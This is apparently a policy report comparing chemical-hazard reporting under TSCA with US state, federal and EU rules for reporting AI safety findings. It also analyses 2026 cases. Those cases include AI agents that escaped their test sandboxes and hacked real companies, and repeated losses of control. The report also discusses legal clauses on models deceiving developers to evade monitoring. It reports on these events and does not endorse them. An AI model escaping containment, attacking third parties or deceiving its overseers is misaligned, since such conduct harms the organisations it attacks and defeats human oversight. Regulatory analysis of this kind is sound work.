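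Secrecy also makes it harder to share information within government. The auditors found that other EPA offices and federal agencies often avoided confidential data because of the clearances and locked rooms it required. State officials could not see it at all. Strynar and Lindstrom could have applied for clearance to look up GenX, but then they could not have published what they learned.

Congress tightened the rules for confidentiality claims in 2016. Companies must now justify most claims when they make them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. They must also give EPA a redacted copy that the agency can publish.

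### From a notice to a restriction

Under the original law, EPA rarely restricted a chemical even after reading and assessing a notice about it. The auditors counted nine chemicals regulated in almost 18 years, and the details make that record look weaker. Four were ingredients of metalworking fluids. Among the other five, Congress had ordered EPA to regulate PCBs, the dioxin rule covered one manufacturer's waste, and a court threw out most of the asbestos rule.

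A federal appeals court rejected EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, although the agency had spent ten years preparing it and had stronger evidence of harm than it has for almost any other substance. Under TSCA at the time, EPA had to show that a risk was "unreasonable", which meant weighing the harm against the economic cost of a restriction. The court also expected EPA to consider each milder option, beginning with warning labels, before a ban. EPA officials later told auditors that they would most likely not attempt another comprehensive ban. A notice about one rat study was therefore unlikely to lead to a ban, since even the evidence on asbestos had not met the standard.

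The count of nine leaves out most of what EPA did about new chemicals. By 1994 it had reviewed 23,971 and taken some action on about 10 percent. It had put 626 under consent orders like the one for GenX, and companies had withdrawn another 974 after learning that EPA planned to require tests or controls. EPA could act on a new chemical that merely *may* present an unreasonable risk, so a finding gave EPA stronger grounds to act before the chemical went on sale than the same finding did in a notice five years later.

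TSCA had one provision that could require EPA to make a decision about information it received. If EPA received data suggesting a significant risk of serious or widespread harm from cancer, gene mutations or birth defects, it had 180 days, extendable by 90, to start regulating or explain publicly why the risk was not unreasonable. But EPA decided what counted as significant, and its officials said they used a high threshold. EPA took no regulatory action on cyclohexanone, a solvent that harmed animal embryos and to which more than 839,000 workers were exposed.

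The 2016 amendments made it legally easier for EPA to restrict a chemical. EPA now considers cost only when choosing a restriction, not when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. The amendments also gave EPA much more work, with new rules to write and deadlines to meet. Bergeson & Campbell's *OIG Concludes That Lack of Planning Risks EPA's Ability to Meet TSCA* summarizes a 2020 finding by the inspector general that poor planning put those deadlines at risk.

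This workload may have contributed to the neglect of the notices. Robert Sussman, a former EPA appointee quoted in *EPA's failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire* (Crunden, 2022), blamed the priorities of the agency's leaders. An understaffed office will tend to put work with a legal deadline first, and the deadlines for evaluating an existing chemical start when EPA selects it for review, not when a company submits a notice.

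## What US law has required AI developers to report

The federal government has only once ordered AI developers to report their safety test results, in an executive order that lasted less than 15 months. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that deal mainly with incidents and with what a company publishes when it releases a model. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may not have to tell anyone for months, or at all.

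### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The law firm Covington (2023) read it as requiring developers of certain models to run red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and to report to the federal government. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". According to the think tank CNAS (2023), it defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, a number California later adopted.

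Because the definition depended on what a model could do, the duty to report applied even if no one had been harmed and the company had not released the model. No US rule since has covered findings of dangerous capabilities as directly.

The reporting requirement had a weak legal basis. Congress had passed no law requiring these reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defense. A later president could end the requirement by signing an order.

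In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter whether they were training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, including some about red-team results, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (US Code, CounselStack copy). The administration explained in its *2025 AI Action Plan* that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

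The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report, and the bureau ran a pilot survey that year. But the government does not appear to have published the responses or named the companies that gave them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company reported a dangerous capability.

### Who must comply with SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar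 year.

A company can usually work out before training whether a model will cross a computing threshold. It would be harder to predict whether the model will cross a threshold based on danger. But a smaller model with the same dangerous ability falls outside the law. The Legislature acknowledged this in its findings and wrote that such models might need further legislation.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state.

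### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four events that a developer must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
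- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere don't count.

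These definitions leave large gaps. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer has no incident to report, although the thief can now run the model without its safeguards. If a model escapes and does $900 million of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone, the damage alone does not make it a reportable incident either.

Deception is the only reportable event that requires no harm, but the model must actually have deceived its developer, so a test showing only that it could do so does not count as an incident.

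If people could soon die or be badly hurt because of such an incident, the developer has only 24 hours to report it to the appropriate authority, which may be the police. This shorter deadline does not apply to an alarming test result unless the result qualifies as a critical safety incident.

### When a test result must be disclosed

Other clauses of SB 53 do cover capability findings. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

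Large developers report on unreleased models mainly through a summary of internal-use risks, which they send to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers often let their staff use a model long before customers can, so the summary could give the state an early warning. But it covers only risks "resulting from internal use", and the state does not receive the test data.

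Suppose a large developer learns in January that an unreleased model can guide beginners through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been harmed and the model has deceived no one, so there is no incident to report. If the company's own researchers use the model, the company may assess that use, decide that none of them is likely to build a weapon, and send Cal OES a reassuring summary in April. The public would learn of the test result in the autumn, when the company releases the model. If the company shelves the model, it never has to publish the result.

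SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The company would violate this rule if it publicly denied its January result in the meantime, but probably not if it kept silent.

An employee could still come forward. SB 53 protects some employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The protection applies even if no harm has occurred, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer on another team who came across the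 January result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees have no personal duty to report, whereas a chemist does under TSCA.

| Provision | Trigger | Does it reach a finding before any harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report: stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm | Death, injury or catastrophic damage | No |
| Incident report: deception | A model deceives its developer outside a test for deception | Only if the model has done it |
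| Transparency report | Release of a model | Yes, in summary |
| Internal-use summary | An assessment of risk from the company's own use | Partly, in summary |
| Ban on misleading statements | A statement by the company | Only if the company speaks |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee's decision to come forward | Yes, if the danger is serious enough |

### Confidentiality and penalties

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The state may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

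Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the state. It also prevents customers, researchers and rivals' safety teams from seeing the incident reports themselves and pointing out what is missing.

According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General enforces. That maximum is less than a day's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

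### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026), *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York will therefore learn of most capability findings when a model is released, as California does.

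New York and California differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents. New York gives them 72 hours. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A faster deadline helps only with events that count as incidents, and New York's definition also generally requires harm or deception by a model.

New York has done more to build an office that can handle the reports. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them, and share the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California's SB 53 has no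 such fee. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, and California's law has a similar provision. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could notice a test result that the company had left out of its public summaries, which nobody in the other two states is routinely able to do.

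### Whether developers have to test

Neither California nor New York requires developers to run a specific test. In California, a developer's safety framework must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model. The developer must then follow that framework. The duty to test is therefore indirect, because it depends on the framework each developer writes for itself.

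A large developer could hardly comply with SB 53 using a framework that involved no assessment, but it could promise something vague. A company that commits to a particular experiment before each release gives the Attorney General something definite to check, while one that promises "appropriate evaluations" risks much less. According to an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no particular standards and simply called for developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

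Illinois's audits will add an outside check, but auditing a company does not necessarily test what its models can do. California also moved toward more verification in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### SB 53 in its first year

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the company's safety commitments rather than a safety incident. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and at that level the framework called for protections against a model deceiving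 people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguous, and that it had intended to require those protections only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

The incident clause was first seriously tested that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a state Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

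KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons, that nobody had been hurt and that the law excludes safety evaluations. The second reason is too broad, because SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. Snow's answer therefore doesn't make clear how the office interprets the clause on deception.

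Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first official count of incidents is due on January 1, 2027. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that companies had failed to report, or that the definition of an incident was too narrow.

SB 53 filings go to Cal OES, which has many other duties. The instructions for submitting them are on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the agency's web page for the state's cyber-defense hub. The law requires the agency to review developers' incident reports but doesn't specify how many people should do it, what expertise they need or how quickly they should finish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, lists how to sort incident information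 among the design choices California still has to make. One contributor to the study has since joined Cal OES, and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's biggest enforcement action so far has relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI. Duball reported the subpoena on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta announced a lawsuit on November 16.

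The first page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The case may still involve SB 53, because the unfair-competition law lets the state base claims on violations of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

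Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment but reported no reply that day. In July, a spokesperson had said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack.

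If the figure of 80 is right, the state learned it by investigating after one attack became public. Developers had to file an incident report on any of those losses of control only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the law describes. The quarterly summaries might have mentioned some of the risk, but they cover assessments and need not list events.

Newsom had already responded to the summer's events with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought together experts to recommend changes. The governor's office published their advice two days after the lawsuit, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under their recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more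 kinds of incident, and the state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. The experts also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The Legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Mandatory testing would close the largest gap in SB 53 only if companies also had to report the results promptly. If an independent tester found a dangerous capability in January but the state still received the result in an autumn summary, the test would do little to help the state.

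### The companies' objections and the sponsors' replies

SB 53 is narrow because an earlier, stronger bill failed. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject it, calling the risks "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to SB 53, which also uses a computing threshold.

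Wiener then based SB 53 on the advice of a working group that Newsom had convened. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the bill as applying the group's principle of "trust, but verify". At one stage the bill required yearly outside audits from 2030. A later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that Wiener responded to opposition by dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million.

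OpenAI mainly objected to separate state rules. It wanted the state to make sure companies followed federal and international safety arrangements instead. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with regulations that slowed innovation. The Legislature answered in the findings of SB 53 that developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all did so consistently or in enough detail.

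The complaint about separate state rules has some merit, since a developer may soon have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, and also satisfy an auditor in Illinois. But California and New York use nearly the same definitions, so a company can write one report that meets the stricter deadline. The extra cost looks small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

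Other critics think SB 53 relies too much on trust in developers, with too little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

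*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI now wanted the state to strengthen SB 53. Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong, but later told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The two statements are compatible because Wiener had described SB 53 as the bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom's office replied to critics that the law "was designed to be updated".

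### Federal action since the revocation

Congress has not replaced the 2023 order with a reporting law, but some members have tried to block state laws. In November 2025, a clause proposed for the annual defense bill would have overridden state laws on AI risks. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), from the California Attorney General's office, reports that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed it, arguing that states must be free to protect their residents. Congress left the clause out. In December, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days later, according to the law firm Jones Walker. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 remained in force.

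The Trump administration's approach to frontier models has been voluntary. According to CPO Magazine, Trump was about to sign an order in mid-May 2026 that would have set up a national security review of up to 90 days, with some compulsory elements, but dropped it after technology leaders lobbied against it. Executive Order 14409 followed in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

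A company that takes part may face more probing questions about its red-team results, so the government could again see some capability findings. But the company with the most worrying result may have the most reason not to take part. The government would also be storing sensitive details about models in federal systems, which attackers might target. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those of the 2023 order, but the order does not require licensing or advance approval.

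The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. He expected a chance to pass one in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives. Its effect on the reporting of capability findings would depend largely on whether it added to state duties or replaced them, and whether it required companies to report test results before releasing a model.

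## What the European Union requires AI developers to report

A company that offers one of the most advanced AI models in the European Union must test it for serious risks, even if it has no reason to suspect any. If the company has signed the EU's code of practice, it must also send regulators the results by the day it releases the model, whether they are alarming or reassuring. Under section 8(e), by contrast, a company has to report only when it has learned of evidence of a risk.

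Developers send their reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The binding rules are in the AI Act, which EU lawmakers passed in 2024. Most of the detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security.

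### The notice that a model has crossed the threshold

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with effects that could spread on a large scale. The EU presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

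The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. This requirement does not depend on a test result. Once the AI Office has the notice, it knows that the model exists and can ask about it.

The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold.

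### Binding duties and voluntary commitments

Under Article 55 of the Act, providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The article doesn't specify which experiments to run or how many days a company has to report an incident, and it doesn't require a regular safety report. The Code fills in these details for companies that sign it.

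| Duty | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Required, using state-of-the-art methods | Lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release |
| Give the AI Office the results | On request | By release, with later updates |
| Report serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Publish safety results | Not required | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

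Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Samwald and colleagues wrote that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

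### A report whatever the tests show

Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They must assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and humans losing control of the model. They must include all test results relevant to these risks in the report, explain how they ran and scored the tests, justify their conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, and state what would make that justification fail.

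The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. The company also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why it used none.

Suppose a new provider realizes on January 5 that a model in training will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission by January 19. If it has signed the Code, it must also approve a safety framework by February 16 and give the AI Office access to it within five business days. If it releases the model on June 1, the Model Report is due that day. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it thinks the provider is acting in good faith, but the provider must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with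 the release.

If the AI Office has received no report by June 1, it knows that one is missing. Under section 8(e), when a chemical company files no notice, EPA can't tell whether the company found nothing, ran no tests or hid a bad study. The Code also removes much of the advantage of not testing, since a signatory that skips its tests must still file a report and has no results to put in it.

The reporting schedule works best for companies that have signed the Code. The AI Office has no fixed date on which to expect a Model Report from other companies, so it has to request the evidence. The schedule also makes a missing report easy to notice. But a report submitted on time can still describe a weak experiment or omit one with damaging results, and that omission is harder to notice.

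### Bad results before and after release

Suppose that in March the same company finds that its unreleased model can guide beginners through making a dangerous virus. Under the Code, it may not continue developing or using the model unless it judges the risk acceptable, so it would have to add safeguards and assess the model again. But it would not have to report the result in March. The AI Office would receive the full results on June 1, while California would get a published summary.

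If the company cancels the release, it never has to submit a Model Report on that model. The AI Office might still learn something about the model's capabilities, because a report on an existing model must include a general description, which could be a sentence or two, of how the capabilities of the company's more advanced models may differ.

The Code's requirement after a model's release is closer to section 8(e). A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". This could happen if a better testing method reveals an ability that earlier tests missed, or if a near miss shows that a safeguard doesn't work. The signatory must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then send it within five business days.

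Companies and regulators could argue over "materially undermined" just as they have argued over "substantial risk", and EPA at least sets a limit of 30 days. Unlike a company reporting to EPA, though, a signatory cannot put the question off indefinitely. It must update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless a model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month from release, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

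### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Incident reports have a separate timetable, which starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
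| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must report an incident without waiting for proof if it suspects that its model is reasonably likely to have caused it. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days after resolving the incident.

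These categories are broader than California's. For example, a signatory must report stolen weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt. But the Code sets no deadline for near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a model breaks out of its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers, the company probably does not have to file an incident report, though it may have to update its Model Report.

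Samwald and colleagues wrote that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. EPA made a similar concession to chemical companies in April 1991. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares the principle to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty. But doubts remain about whether the principle will hold in practice.

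### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime the AI Office received information from providers and held what it called "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, but enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models started on schedule.

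The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the largest developers, that maximum fine is far higher than California's, which is $1 million per violation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the EU could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

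The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some.

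The best-known requests went to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic, whose models had hacked three other organizations during tests. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on July 31 that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. If so, the Commission received early notice of the Hugging Face attack, which California's emergency office said did not require a report.

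The two companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to press reports relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office then asked for all instances in which models had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The request for all instances suggests that earlier disclosures had not given the Office a full list, perhaps because some escapes did not count as serious incidents.

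On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong legal defense, because the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports that view somewhat by requiring providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. If the companies' interpretation prevails, the AI Office will have much less power to demand results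 from models that are still in development.

Under the Commission's draft rules, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart a five-year time limit on fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### Who reads the reports

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The Code's drafters had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Fortune reported on July 31 that the EU was expanding the office and setting up a new enforcement team.

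The number of reports should be manageable. If 15 providers each sent six Model Reports or updates a year, the evaluation unit would receive 90, or 2.5 for each member of staff. EPA's estimate of its own labor implies about 290 substantial-risk notices a year for each full-time employee. But a Model Report should take far longer to read than a typical notice, and the unit's staff also have to test models.

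The drafters worried about the staff's expertise as well as their numbers. They urged the Commission to pay technical staff much more than usual and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done. They also wanted a separate team to follow new developments in AI, because the office's existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

### Objections from developers and civil society

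The law firm Latham & Watkins warned in 2025 that the Code's extensive obligations might conflict with companies' existing procedures. It also found the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, though it noted that this gave companies some leeway. The Code reduces the burden somewhat by letting smaller companies file less detailed reports and any company reuse assessments that are still valid. Most of the remaining work is testing that a careful developer would do anyway.

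Confidentiality is a more serious concern for developers. A Model Report describes how the company built the model, its security measures and its plans for the next six months, which would interest competitors and attackers. Signatories can leave sensitive commercial and security details out of the published summary, and EU law requires the AI Office to keep the full report confidential. However, this prevents outside researchers from seeing the complete results and judging whether the tests were any good.

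Civil society groups mainly object that the AI Office has to trust what providers tell it. In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its supporters included the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics within the EU had complained about the pace and resources of enforcement.

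Companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans, and the EU says this makes the law strong enough, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But a fine deters a company from omitting a bad result only if somebody might discover the omission.

The random samples offer a limited check. If a model gave dangerous help in one test run out of ten, five random samples would include an example only about 41 percent of the time. The Code also requires the company to send any other runs that matter for understanding the risk, but the company decides which ones do. An employee could now report a missing test through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the Office can evaluate the model itself once it knows what to look for.

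## Four AI findings of 2026 tested against the reporting rules

Four findings from the second half of 2026 show what reports the American and European rules would produce. Anthropic assessed how much its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. One of its models attacked a real software project during a British government test. An OpenAI model in training got onto the internet. The Chinese company Moonshot let anyone download a model with strong hacking skills.

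All four findings became public, mostly because a company or a government tester chose to publish them. Nobody has announced a legal report on any of them, but this silence is only weak evidence that no report exists, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and the EU keeps developers' safety reports confidential.

A US law copied from section 8(e), with "AI model" in place of "chemical", would require a developer to tell a federal agency within 30 days about evidence of a substantial risk from its model, unless the developer knew that the agency already had the information. Section 8(e) concerns only injury to health or the environment, so a literal copy would cover a cyberattack on a hospital but might not cover one that destroyed a bank's records. The hypothetical version discussed here therefore also covers serious damage to property and computer systems.

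No court or regulator is known to have classified any of the four findings under the reporting rules, so the answers below are interpretations of the legal texts.

### Anthropic's judgments on weapons

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document about how it tested the model and what it found. For chemical and biological risks, the company uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people make weapons that already exist. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

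Before either result, Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 models. It called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company releases these models in two forms. The form called Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version.

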